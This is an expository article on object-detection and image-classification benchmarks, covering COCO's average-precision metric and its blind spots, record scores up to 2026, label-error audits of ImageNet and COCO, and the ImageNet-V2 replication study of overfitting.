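- Only the 100 most confident boxes count. An online summary of the metric by ztlevi gives this limit as 100 per picture across all classes, but the code applies it to each class separately. The difference matters for a detector that outputs 300 boxes per picture, as some do. *GRAIN* (2026), which also tests detectors on denser scenes, uses a limit of 500 where a dataset's official rules set one.

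### AP depends only on the order of the confidences

The program uses confidences only to sort boxes. Applying any strictly increasing function, such as squaring or dividing by 100, to every confidence in a class keeps the boxes in the same order. The program then matches boxes to objects as before, so precision and recall are the same at every rank and AP doesn't change.

For example, suppose the five boxes above have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. A second detector outputs the same boxes but divides each confidence by 100. Both detectors have an AP of 0.756 at an IoU threshold of 0.50. A user who acts only on boxes with a confidence above 0.5 would get five boxes from the first detector and none from the second.

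The confidence doesn't have to look like a probability, because the scoring program uses it only to rank the boxes. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes a model that can write out its boxes as text, without confidences. To compute AP, its developers used the area of each box as its confidence, which is a reasonable guess at the order if larger objects are easier to find.

AP partly reflects badly set confidences. The program ranks boxes from all the pictures together, so if a detector's confidences are too high in dark pictures, its false alarms there will rank above good boxes from bright ones, and its AP will fall. But if the confidences for every box in a class are twice what they should be, the ranking and the AP stay the same. Since the program ranks each class separately, the distortion can also differ from class to class without changing the AP. A high AP is evidence that right boxes mostly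 rank above wrong ones, but not that 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right, which other measures check.

### Why low-ranked false alarms are almost free

Adding a thousand wrong boxes below the fifth box in the example lowers precision at the bottom of the list to 3/1,005 but leaves AP at 0.756, because every object has been found by rank 5 and wrong boxes after that don't affect AP.

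Extra guesses can even raise the score. At the threshold of 0.75, the third object was still missing after five boxes. If the detector outputs 95 more boxes with very low confidence and only the last of them is right, the precision at rank 100 is 3%. The program uses that value at 34 recall levels, so AP rises from 0.554 to 0.565, even though 97 of the 100 boxes are wrong.

In a real class, the list covers thousands of pictures, so a low-ranked false alarm usually has some right boxes below it, but it still lowers AP very little. If 3,000 of the first 10,000 boxes are right, one more false alarm lowers the precision from 0.3 to 0.29997. A false alarm at the top of a short list lowers AP far more. Putting one wrong box above the five in the example lowers AP from 0.756 to 0.50.

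Developers therefore have good reason to keep nearly every box, even those with very low confidence, when they compute AP. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, ran the YOLO detectors in their comparison with a confidence cut-off of 0.01, which they call standard. Few people would want a detector in everyday use to show them boxes with 1% confidence, or a car to brake in response to them.

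Some benchmarks limit false alarms directly. For CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes, *GRAIN* reports the share of people missed when the detector may raise between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per picture, averaged over that range. A detector's score doesn't improve if it finds more people only by raising dozens of false alarms per picture.

### Pedestrians and spoons

Each of COCO's 80 classes, including "person" and "spoon", counts for 1/80 of the final score. A detector that finds no people but every spoon gets the same AP as one that finds every person but no spoons, if they do equally well on the other 78 classes.

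Individual objects also get unequal weight. Missing one of a class's N objects lowers that class's AP by roughly p/N, where p is the precision at the point in the ranked list of detections where the object would have appeared. Lin and colleagues count nearly 270,000 people among the 886,000 objects in the 2014 training and validation pictures, which leaves an average of about 7,800 objects for each of the other 79 classes. At equal precision, missing a person lowers the overall score about 1/35 as much as missing an object from an average other class. This is a side effect of giving every class the same weight. If every object had the same weight instead, people would make up almost a third of the score, and a detector could do poorly on rare classes such as toasters with little effect on its score.

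Within a class, missing a child stepping into the road counts as much as missing a spectator in the background. COCO has a separate score for large objects, which could serve as a rough substitute for a score on nearby ones, but it is averaged over all classes. The score also ignores which wrong class a detector chooses. Calling a dog a truck counts the same as calling it a cat, because each produces one miss and one false alarm.

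IoU can also give two different errors the same score. A box that cuts off a fifth of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.8, and so does a box that contains the whole pedestrian plus background equal to a quarter of the pedestrian's area. The second box is safer if a vehicle uses it to judge whether there is room to pass.

AP can also rank two detectors in the wrong order for a given use. Compare the detector in the example with another whose first two boxes are right, whose next seven are wrong and whose tenth is right. Its AP at the same threshold is (34 + 33 + 34 × 0.3) / 101, or about 0.764, slightly better than 0.756. But to find all three objects, its user must accept seven false alarms instead of two. The detector with the lower AP is therefore the better choice if a miss would do great harm. The one with the higher AP finds two objects without any false alarm, so it is better if false alarms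 are harmful and two objects out of three are enough. A user who knows how much harm each kind of error does can pick a cut-off, count misses and false alarms on pictures from the intended setting, and estimate the total harm. COCO can't do this for everyone, because the harms differ between uses.

### How the scoring rules steered design

Before COCO, a detector's box usually had to reach an IoU of 0.50, and a closer fit did not raise the score. Under COCO's average, a box with an IoU of 0.55 passes two thresholds and a box with an IoU of 0.90 passes nine. This rewards precise boxes, and developers have put a lot of work into them.

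One example is Distribution Focal Loss. A simple detector predicts four numbers per box, the distances from a point inside the object to the box's four sides. With Distribution Focal Loss, the detector instead assigns probabilities to a set of possible distances for each side, typically 16, and uses their probability-weighted average. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that their YOLO detectors, the most widely deployed fast detectors in industry, had used this method since version 8.

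Jocher and colleagues removed it from YOLO26 and changed the training procedure to recover the lost precision. It accounted for about 12% of the weights and 20% of the computation in the smallest model of the previous generation. It also limited boxes to about 960 pixels across, too small for some large objects in high-resolution pictures.

Another change in YOLO26 helps it learn from small objects. A YOLO detector lays grids of points over the picture and trains the points inside an object's true box to predict that object. The points in YOLO26's finest grid are 8 pixels apart, so an object less than 8 pixels wide can fall between them, and then the detector learns nothing from it. Jocher and colleagues fixed this by widening the boxes of such objects when choosing which points to train. Those points still learn to predict the original box.

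COCO's rules may not have caused these changes, since users also want tight boxes and detection of small objects. The benchmark's influence is clearer in the training settings. Robinson and colleagues argue that developers have tailored network designs, training schedules and image augmentations to COCO, sometimes making detectors less useful in practice. For example, they write that flipping training images upside down is a bad idea for a self-driving car, because the detector may then report reflections in puddles as people.

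The separate scores show differences that the average hides. ECDet-L, a detector from *EdgeCrafter* (2026), and YOLO26-X have almost the same AP:

| Detector | AP | AP50 | AP75 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-X | 56.9 | 74.1 | 62.1 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| ECDet-L | 57.0 | 75.1 | 61.7 | 38.7 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| RF-DETR-2XL | 60.1 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 76.2 |

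YOLO26-X is 2.6 points better on small objects and 2.3 points worse on large ones. Someone who wants to spot distant pedestrians should probably prefer it, but would see no reason to from the first column alone. Even RF-DETR-2XL, the best of the three, scores 33 points lower on small objects than on large ones.

### The best scores from 2015 to 2026

COCO scores come from two sets of pictures. One is test-dev, part of the test set, whose labels are secret, as in the ImageNet contest. The other is val2017, the 5,000 validation pictures from 2017, whose labels are public. A detector's scores on the two sets are usually close but not interchangeable.

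*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the ResNet paper, reported an AP of 37.4 on test-dev for the combination of networks that won that year's COCO detection contest. *Swin Transformer* (2021) reached 58.7. *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training* (2022) introduced the Co-DETR training method, and its best model scored 66.0. The record rose by 21 points in the first six years and by 7 more in the next year or two.

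Since then the largest models have hardly improved. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 66.0 on val2017 with a network of 1.9 billion weights. *DINOv3* (2025) reports two scores, 65.6 and 66.1, for a network of 7 billion weights, compared with 65.4 and 65.9 for a Co-DETR detector whose main network has 300 million. Its achievement was to reach these scores while keeping the 7 billion weights fixed and training only a detector of 100 million weights on top. *DINOv3* describes performance on COCO as "mostly saturated". Errors in COCO's boxes may be part of the reason, especially at the strictest thresholds.

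Real-time detectors have kept improving and are now about 6 points behind. Robinson and colleagues define them as detectors that take at most 40 milliseconds per picture. RF-DETR-2XL scores 60.1 on val2017 and takes 17.2 milliseconds on an NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor. Robinson and colleagues believe it is the first real-time detector to pass 60 on that set.

Jocher and colleagues report a COCO score of 57.5 for YOLO26-X, while later comparisons list 56.9. The model can run with or without non-maximum suppression, and the higher score probably comes from running it with suppression.

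*GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a COCO score of 59.4 for its largest model, GTR-X, and 58.6 for RF-DETR-X. On an RTX 4090, GTR-X takes 2.1 milliseconds and RF-DETR-X takes 3.2. The paper's main comparison leaves out the larger RF-DETR-2XL, so GTR-X has the highest score in that table but doesn't hold the record.

Much of GTR-X's advantage comes from extra training data. Before training it on COCO, Feng and colleagues trained it on Objects365, another collection of photographs with boxes. Without that step, GTR-X scores 56.2, 1.7 points below ECDet-X, a detector also trained without Objects365. Scores without the extra data are better for comparing network designs, while scores with it are more useful for choosing a detector to use.

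### Reading a small lead

A detector's reported AP and speed may come from different versions of it. Developers often convert a network to less precise arithmetic to make it faster, and Robinson and colleagues found that papers often report the converted version's speed with the original's accuracy. For a medium-sized YOLOv8, the published AP was 50.2, but the converted version scored 47.3. D-FINE, another fast detector, fell from 55.1 to 0.5 after a simple conversion, and recovered to 55.0 after Robinson and colleagues changed a setting in the conversion code.

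Sampling error is another reason to distrust small differences. AP has no simple formula for it, but one can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 5,000 pictures from val2017 at random, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much AP varies. *GRAIN* does this with 2,000 draws. The main comparisons in *GTR* and *RF-DETR* give no intervals for sampling error, so it is hard to say whether a lead of a few tenths of a point would hold on another 5,000 pictures.

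Small leads are even less reliable because developers can check their results on val2017 as often as they like, as they can with ImageNet's validation set. Robinson and colleagues warn against choosing and grading models on the same pictures, but they also report results on val2017, and their method compares thousands of versions of a network on validation pictures. If a detector is chosen this way, a score of 60.1 is weak evidence that it would score above 60 on new pictures.

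As evidence that the problem is real, they point to D-FINE, whose developers tried many settings on COCO's validation pictures. They write that D-FINE does worse than RT-DETR, the detector it builds on, on RF100-VL, a collection of 100 other detection datasets. In their table, D-FINE trails only on AP50, by 0.2 points. On AP, the medium-sized D-FINE still leads by 1.0 point, compared with 6.0 on COCO. Scores on RF100-VL are generally closer together, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The largest RF-DETR beats the smallest by 12.1 points on COCO and 5.5 on RF100-VL, and at that ratio a lead of 6.0 would shrink to about 3.

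## How many of the labels are wrong, and does it matter?

The ImageNet organisers estimated from a sample of test pictures that 0.3% of the labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures in 2026 and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. The validation and test pictures came from one pool, so the difference between the two error rates must come mainly from how people checked the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill". The workers who confirmed such labels had not seen the list of other classes.

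The best model in the comparison by Volkov and colleagues disagrees with the original labels on 8.7% of pictures. If more than 8.7% of the labels are wrong, these disagreements may come as much from wrong labels as from the model's own errors.

### Four kinds of fault

- The label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues found a suspension bridge labelled "pier" and a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts, and the team settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.
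- Several labels are valid. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, its space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a hooded sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes.
- Classes overlap. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Despite the organisers' efforts, some classes even contain others: every agaric is a mushroom, and both are on the list.
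- No class fits. Nothing in the picture belongs to any of the 1,000 classes.

An auditor can replace a wrong label, accept any of several valid labels, and treat duplicate classes as one, but has to remove a picture that shows nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. Audits report different error rates for ImageNet partly because they count these faults differently.

### The audits of 2020 to 2024

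Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation pictures, ten per class, and had annotators choose every fitting label from a shortlist. Beyer and colleagues covered the whole validation set. They used six image models to propose labels, and kept the original label without a check wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people judged each proposed label for the remaining 24,889 pictures, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to people who seemed to make more mistakes. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no label left.

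Beyer and colleagues called the new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". A model's ReaL accuracy is the share of pictures for which its first guess is among the accepted labels. Each extra point of ordinary accuracy went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so close to half of the later progress did not show up in ReaL accuracy.

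Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to flag 5,440 validation pictures whose labels it rated improbable. For each picture, five workers then compared the original label with the model's suggestion. In 2,916 cases, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. This is a lower bound, since nobody checked the unflagged pictures. But it includes 597 pictures for which most workers thought both labels were right, and those wouldn't count as errors in a multi-label audit.

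A 2022 study by Vasudevan and colleagues found that roughly half of the top models' remaining mistakes were not genuine mistakes, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026). In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) compared the earlier audits and found problems in the class list itself. For example, pictures in the class "tiger cat" show tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The corrected labels from different audits also contradicted each other, so some of the same researchers started again from scratch.

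### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues call their new labels ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, who were not experts in most of the subjects, and gave them related classes in groups. Before labelling anything, an annotator studied the pictures in a group and wrote a working definition of each class. The annotator then drew a box around each object and could consult suggestions from two image models.

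At first the annotators tried to mark every object they could find. Some were a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so what they marked depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the task to objects that people notice on first viewing.

Annotators are now going through the pictures a second time, with suggestions from multimodal language models, which accept both text and images. In an earlier trial on difficult pictures, annotators accepted all or part of the answer from one such model, GPT-4o, in about half the cases where its answer differed from theirs, so neither the annotators nor the model would have been reliable alone.

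| Labels found in the picture | Original label valid | Original label not valid |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column totals 6,036 pictures, which is the 12%. It includes the 3.8% of pictures that show no listed object. Among pictures that do show one, 8.6% of the original labels are wrong. Only 57% of the pictures in the validation set meet the contest's scoring assumption that each has one valid label, the original one.

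Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the pictures have several valid labels. By their count, the figure was 14.9% for ReaL and 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues. They attribute their higher rate to their early attempt to mark everything, so the rate depends on the instructions as well as the pictures. All seven of their annotators had European backgrounds, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

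### Credit for repeating a mistake

Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the 48,114 pictures that show a listed object. The table includes six of these models. The last column, calculated from the researchers' results, gives the minimum share of the 4,150 wrong labels on these pictures that each model reproduced.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | Wrong labels reproduced |
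|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 | no minimum |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | +6.1 | no minimum |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | +2.3 | 14% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | +1.2 | 20% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | +1.2 | 21% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.1 | 33% |

The multimodal language models (the first two rows) gain 5 to 6 points. SigLIP2-g, which was trained on web images and their captions, gains about 2. The models that Volkov and colleagues class as supervised (the last three rows) gain at most 1.2.

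The new labels barely change how many pictures EVA-02 gets right, because its gains nearly equal its losses. It agrees with the original label on 43,943 pictures. Among the pictures whose original label is valid, it is right on 42,571 under the new labels, so at least 1,372 of its agreements are with labels that the annotators rejected. It loses credit for those but gains credit for 1,396 other pictures, where it had named an object that the original label missed.

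The training labels came from the same kind of search and check as the test labels, so a model can learn the same mistakes. If searches for one snake species kept returning photos of another, the training set has that mistake too. In some of the 1,372 cases, the original label may have been right and the new annotators, who are not snake experts, may have been wrong.

Beyer and colleagues found something similar in pictures with several valid labels. A model that knew every valid label and picked one at random would match the original label on 30% of the pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard. Noisy Student, a leading model of the day, matched it on 71%. It had learned which of the objects the label usually refers to. Part of that may be a fair judgement of which object is most prominent, but part is knowledge of how the builders collected the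 pictures.

The scores in the table also rose because multi-label scoring is more lenient. A model that answers "desk" for the photograph of the mouse is now marked right, so a score of 77.6% on the new labels is not comparable with ordinary ImageNet scores from the past decade.

Volkov and colleagues restored a strict test by cropping the pictures to 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. Eight models were 10 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these crops than on whole pictures. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, which put it behind two versions of SigLIP2. But cropping also removes the object's surroundings, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of a stricter test.

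### Keeping what models get wrong

Once models do well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the pictures that current models get wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen. A model can fail on a picture because the picture is hard or because its label is wrong, and the screen keeps both kinds.

Guo tested this on ImageNet's validation pictures, using ReImageNet to decide which labels were wrong. Excluding pictures the annotators were unsure about, 11.1% of labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 supervised classifiers missed.

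Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all pictures that remain after the screen, and c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that remain. The share of wrong labels among the remaining pictures is then πc/f. This is higher than π when the screen removes a larger share of the correctly labelled pictures than of the wrongly labelled ones. The last two columns below follow from Guo's figures.

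| Pictures kept | Share of all pictures | Wrong labels among them | Wrongly labelled pictures kept | Correctly labelled pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed by one ResNet-50 | about 25% | 28% | about 63% | about 20% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% | about 1.7% |

Adding classifiers removes correctly labelled pictures faster than wrongly labelled ones. One of the classifiers eventually recognises the object in a correctly labelled picture, but a wrongly labelled picture is removed only if a classifier makes the same mistake. Each time a stricter screen halved the number of remaining pictures, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

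Only 11% of the remaining pictures were suitable for a hard test, in that they had a correct label, they showed a single labelled object and every classifier got them wrong. For 71%, at least one classifier had named something in the picture.

Both ReImageNet and ReaL used models to suggest labels, which could make annotators more likely to reject a label that the models didn't predict. So Guo also used a separate human relabelling of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 pictures collected in the same way as ImageNet's. Of the pictures in that set whose original label none of the 66 classifiers predicted, 67% had wrong labels.

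### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-Hard is a test set of pictures that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still faulty.

About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 pictures come from ImageNet, so Guo could look most of them up in ReImageNet. For 32% of those with a clear answer, none of the labels that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct. The other half includes sketches and photographs from other test sets. One annotator labelled 200 pictures from that half without seeing the models' answers. Of the 143 that the annotator could decide, 41% had wrong labels. Weighting the two results by source gives an estimate of 36% wrong labels for the whole set.

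The best model's score on the ImageNet half rises from 62.5% to 70.5% when the classes from ReImageNet are added to the accepted answers. Guo also tried a stricter rule that accepts only the classes from ReImageNet and leaves out pictures with no listed object. Under that rule, the gain shrank to 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of −0.2 to 2.2. The model lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes because it had given a wrong label that the benchmark accepted.

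ImageNet-A, which researchers use to test robustness, also began by selecting pictures that models got wrong, but its labels seem no worse than ImageNet's. In a blind check of 200 pictures, the annotator could judge 140 and found 10% of those mislabelled, with an interval of 5% to 16%, which is not measurably higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. The evidence is thin, because the rate across all 200 would be 7% if the 60 undecided pictures were all labelled correctly and 37% if they were all mislabelled.

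Two features of ImageNet-A may explain the difference. After the screen, people selected clear pictures of single objects. The screen also let the classifier choose among only 200 classes, which removed more pictures, but not disproportionately the correctly labelled ones. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's own pictures, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong, far below the 60% expected from how few pictures remained. Human selection probably lowered ImageNet-A's rate further.

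Guo had two recent AI models judge the ImageNet-A pictures, and they found only one of the annotator's errors. Volkov and colleagues took pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed, and compared how often the two models contradicted the label in ImageNet-A and in ImageNet. From the difference, they estimated that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong. The same method gives at least 4.4% for ImageNet-V2. It assumes that when the two models agree, they are wrong as often on the set being tested as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because a model failed on them.

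### Missing objects in COCO

COCO has 80 everyday classes, so annotators seldom choose the wrong name. They more often miss an object or draw it badly.

*ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) ranks COCO's pictures by how suspicious their labels are, comparing the labelled boxes with those of a detector that didn't train on the picture. A very confident detection with no labelled object nearby makes a picture suspicious. In one example, the detector found, with a confidence of 0.998, a fire hydrant that the annotators had missed. Of the 100 most suspicious pictures, 71 had label errors. After looking through pictures at various ranks, Tkachenko and colleagues estimated that 5% of COCO's pictures have an overlooked object, 3% a badly placed box and 0.7% a wrong class.

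Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled the 5,000 validation pictures and found far more errors. Some annotators marked every object they could see, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Comparing the old and new labels revealed 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and 254 wrong classes.

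Most of the missing objects are small or unclear. Only 2,685 of them, about 7% of the original number, are at least 40 pixels high and have a class that got at least 80% support. The 40% also includes objects that COCO's builders had deliberately left inside crowd regions. Experts who checked a sample of 600 pictures estimated that the original labels missed 13.1% of objects. Adding those would raise the total by only about 15%.

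COCO's outlines also have faults. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) note that annotators drew the outlines as polygons, which left rough edges and could not exclude the holes in scissor handles. Some television outlines include the figurines in front of the television, while others don't. To make a revised version called COCO-ReM, Singh and colleagues redrew the outlines with a segmentation model, added objects from a more complete set of labels for the same pictures, and checked the validation set by hand.

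They then rescored fifty detectors on the outlines the detectors produced, measuring IoU between areas of pixels instead of boxes. All fifty had a higher AP on COCO-ReM, and the best gained 7.7 points. For four strong detectors, better edges raised the average AP from 49.6 to 57.3, and the added objects then lowered it to 55.6. By contrast, all six detectors that Penquitt and colleagues tested lost between 0.1 and 5.2 points of AP on that team's corrected labels, because the score used boxes and the labels added many small objects.

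Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, showed how much a detector adapts to the way people drew its training labels. Annotators at the company Sama had redrawn COCO's training and validation labels, with tighter outlines and more crowds split into separate objects. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one type of detector on each set of training labels, then scored both detectors on each set of validation labels. The table gives the AP for boxes.

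| | Tested on COCO | Tested on Sama-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on COCO | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Trained on Sama-COCO | 38.4 | 40.9 |

Each detector did better on labels drawn in the style it had learned. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored Sama's boxes against COCO's as if they were a detector's output, and got an AP of 48.3, while the best detectors score about 66. The gap suggests that part of a high COCO score comes from learning COCO's rules for what to label and where to draw the edges. It doesn't show that detectors are better than people at finding objects, because Sama's annotators followed different rules and their boxes had no confidence scores to rank them by.

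### Do corrections change the order of models?

Correcting labels changes models' scores more than their ranking. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting ImageNet's label errors left the ranking of the models they tested unchanged. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, no model in Guo's top ten moved by more than two places under the strict rule. Among the six detectors that Penquitt and colleagues tested on COCO, 2 of the 15 pairs swapped places.

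Of the 45 pairs among the ten models in ReImageNet's comparison, 4 change order, and in all four a version of SigLIP overtakes a supervised model, which had more opportunity to learn ImageNet's mistakes. On COCO-ReM, detectors that work out an object's outline from the whole picture often overtake those that first draw a box and then fill it in. Singh and colleagues found that the overtaking models' outlines look sharper to the eye. However, a neural network helped draw COCO-ReM's outlines, and this may favor models that produce similar edges.

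Northcutt and colleagues also compared networks on just the mislabelled pictures. Larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones but the corrected labels less often. ImageNet has too few such pictures to affect the ranking, but if their prevalence rose by 6%, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Someone choosing a model with their own, less carefully labelled test set could therefore pick the worse one.

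The original labels are still good enough to compare two similar models whose scores are several points apart. They are a poor guide when only one of the models trained on the benchmark's own labels, or when the scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

### Confidence measured against faulty labels

Researchers test a model's confidence by comparing it with the share of its answers that match the labels. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pictures with 95% confidence and is right on 950. If 10% of the labels are wrong, regardless of how hard the pictures are, and the model never repeats a wrong label, only 855 answers match. The model then looks overconfident by 9.5 points, though its confidence equals its true accuracy. If a model does repeat wrong labels, those errors are counted as correct answers, and it may look better calibrated than it is.

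Overlapping classes can have the opposite effect. If half of the laptops in the training set are labeled "laptop" and half "notebook", a model does best by giving each name a probability of 50%. It is right half the time when scored against the original labels, which matches its confidence. If either name counts as correct, the model is always right and looks underconfident. A fair test would then need to add up the probabilities of all accepted names.

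In COCO, a confident box around an object that nobody labelled counts as a false alarm. Penquitt and colleagues sorted one detector's apparent false alarms by confidence. Above the best cut-off, 38% pointed to real label errors, and these covered about half of all the errors. This simple ranking found label errors better than ObjectLab did. Missing labels also make a detector look more overconfident than it is. This effect is probably smaller for large, obvious objects, which annotators seldom miss.

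Even a perfect single label leaves out how unsure people were. If 6 of 11 annotators call an animal a cow and 5 call it a sheep, the label "cow" makes 100% confidence look ideal. Penquitt and colleagues kept the annotators' votes and compared each class's share of them with the probability a detector assigned to that class. They measured the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means full agreement and 1 means no overlap. For boxes that matched an object in COCO, the average gap ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 across the six detectors. Some detectors don't output a full set of probabilities, so the team had to construct them, which may account for part of the gap. Across all the detectors and datasets in the study, AP had almost no correlation with the gap when the team computed the gap over all predicted boxes.

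## Does a better score carry over to new images of the same kind?

Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly compared networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and kept the designs and settings that score well. A rising score may therefore partly reflect choices that happen to suit those pictures, which is called adaptive overfitting, rather than better recognition.

As with Baidu's 200 submissions, luck alone could not improve a score much. At a true error of 20%, the luckiest of a million equally good, unrelated models would score only about 0.9 percentage points better than its true accuracy. But researchers base each new design on the last successful one, and choices that build on earlier scores can fit a test set much faster than luck does. Only testing the same models on new pictures can show how much this has happened.

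### Building a second test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

1. They searched Flickr for each class and considered only photographs that users had uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's.
2. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk grids of 48 pictures, with the original kind of instructions. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also contained at least six pictures from the old validation set.
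3. For each picture they calculated the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who said that it showed the class.
4. They drew ten new pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old pictures. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.
5. They looked through the result and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand, though later audits still found label errors.

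They then tested dozens of published classifiers on the 10,000 new pictures, without any retraining. Top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points.

| Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 to 44 |
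| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 to 65 |

Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is at most about 1 point either way, so chance doesn't explain the drop. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014. By that measure, the drop equals about five years of progress. The models still ranked in almost the same order.

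### Overfitting or harder pictures?

Besides chance, a drop like this may occur because the models overfitted to the old pictures or because the new pictures are harder despite the matching. One model's drop isn't enough to separate these causes, so Recht and colleagues compared the drops of many models. Later models come from a longer history of tuning on the old pictures, so if overfitting were the main cause, they should lose more than earlier models. A later model that beat an earlier one by 10 points on the old pictures might then beat it by only 6 on the new ones.

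Each 10 points of accuracy gained on the old pictures went with a gain of about 11 points on the new ones. Accuracy on the new pictures was approximately 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, and the 95% interval for the slope was 1.07 to 1.19. On CIFAR-10, which more groups had the resources to experiment on, the slope was 1.69.

This is good evidence against overfitting that grows as research goes on. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score on new images by about the same number of points.

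The slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because harder pictures alone can push it above 1. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each classifier has a skill and each picture has a difficulty, both on bell-curve scales. If the new pictures are harder by just enough to lower AlexNet's score from 56.5% to 44.0%, the model predicts that PNASNet's score will fall from 82.9% to 73.7% without any overfitting. That is a drop of 9.2 points, compared with 12.5 for AlexNet. PNASNet actually fell to 72.2%. The model is too crude for the remaining 1.5 points to mean much, but a slope of 1.11 could clearly occur alongside a small amount of overfitting.

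Recht and colleagues found direct evidence that small changes in how pictures are selected matter a great deal. They drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using stricter rules.

| How they chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random among those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
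| The ten most often selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The team checked the photographs in all three sets for wrong labels. Even so, the choice of set changes average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as accuracy varies across all the networks developed after AlexNet. Any single figure for "accuracy on ImageNet classes" therefore depends heavily on how clear the pictures had to be for inclusion.

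Researchers still debate why years of reusing the test pictures did so little damage. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on research by Moritz Hardt's group, also describes this as an open question. Recht and colleagues offer two explanations. Researchers may mostly build on results that beat the previous best, which limits how much information about the test pictures leaks into new designs. Or the networks may be too alike to overfit in many different ways, since researchers train nearly all of them by similar methods on the same training set. The experiments don't favour either explanation.

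### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that matching the selection frequencies still left the new pictures harder than the old ones, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture.

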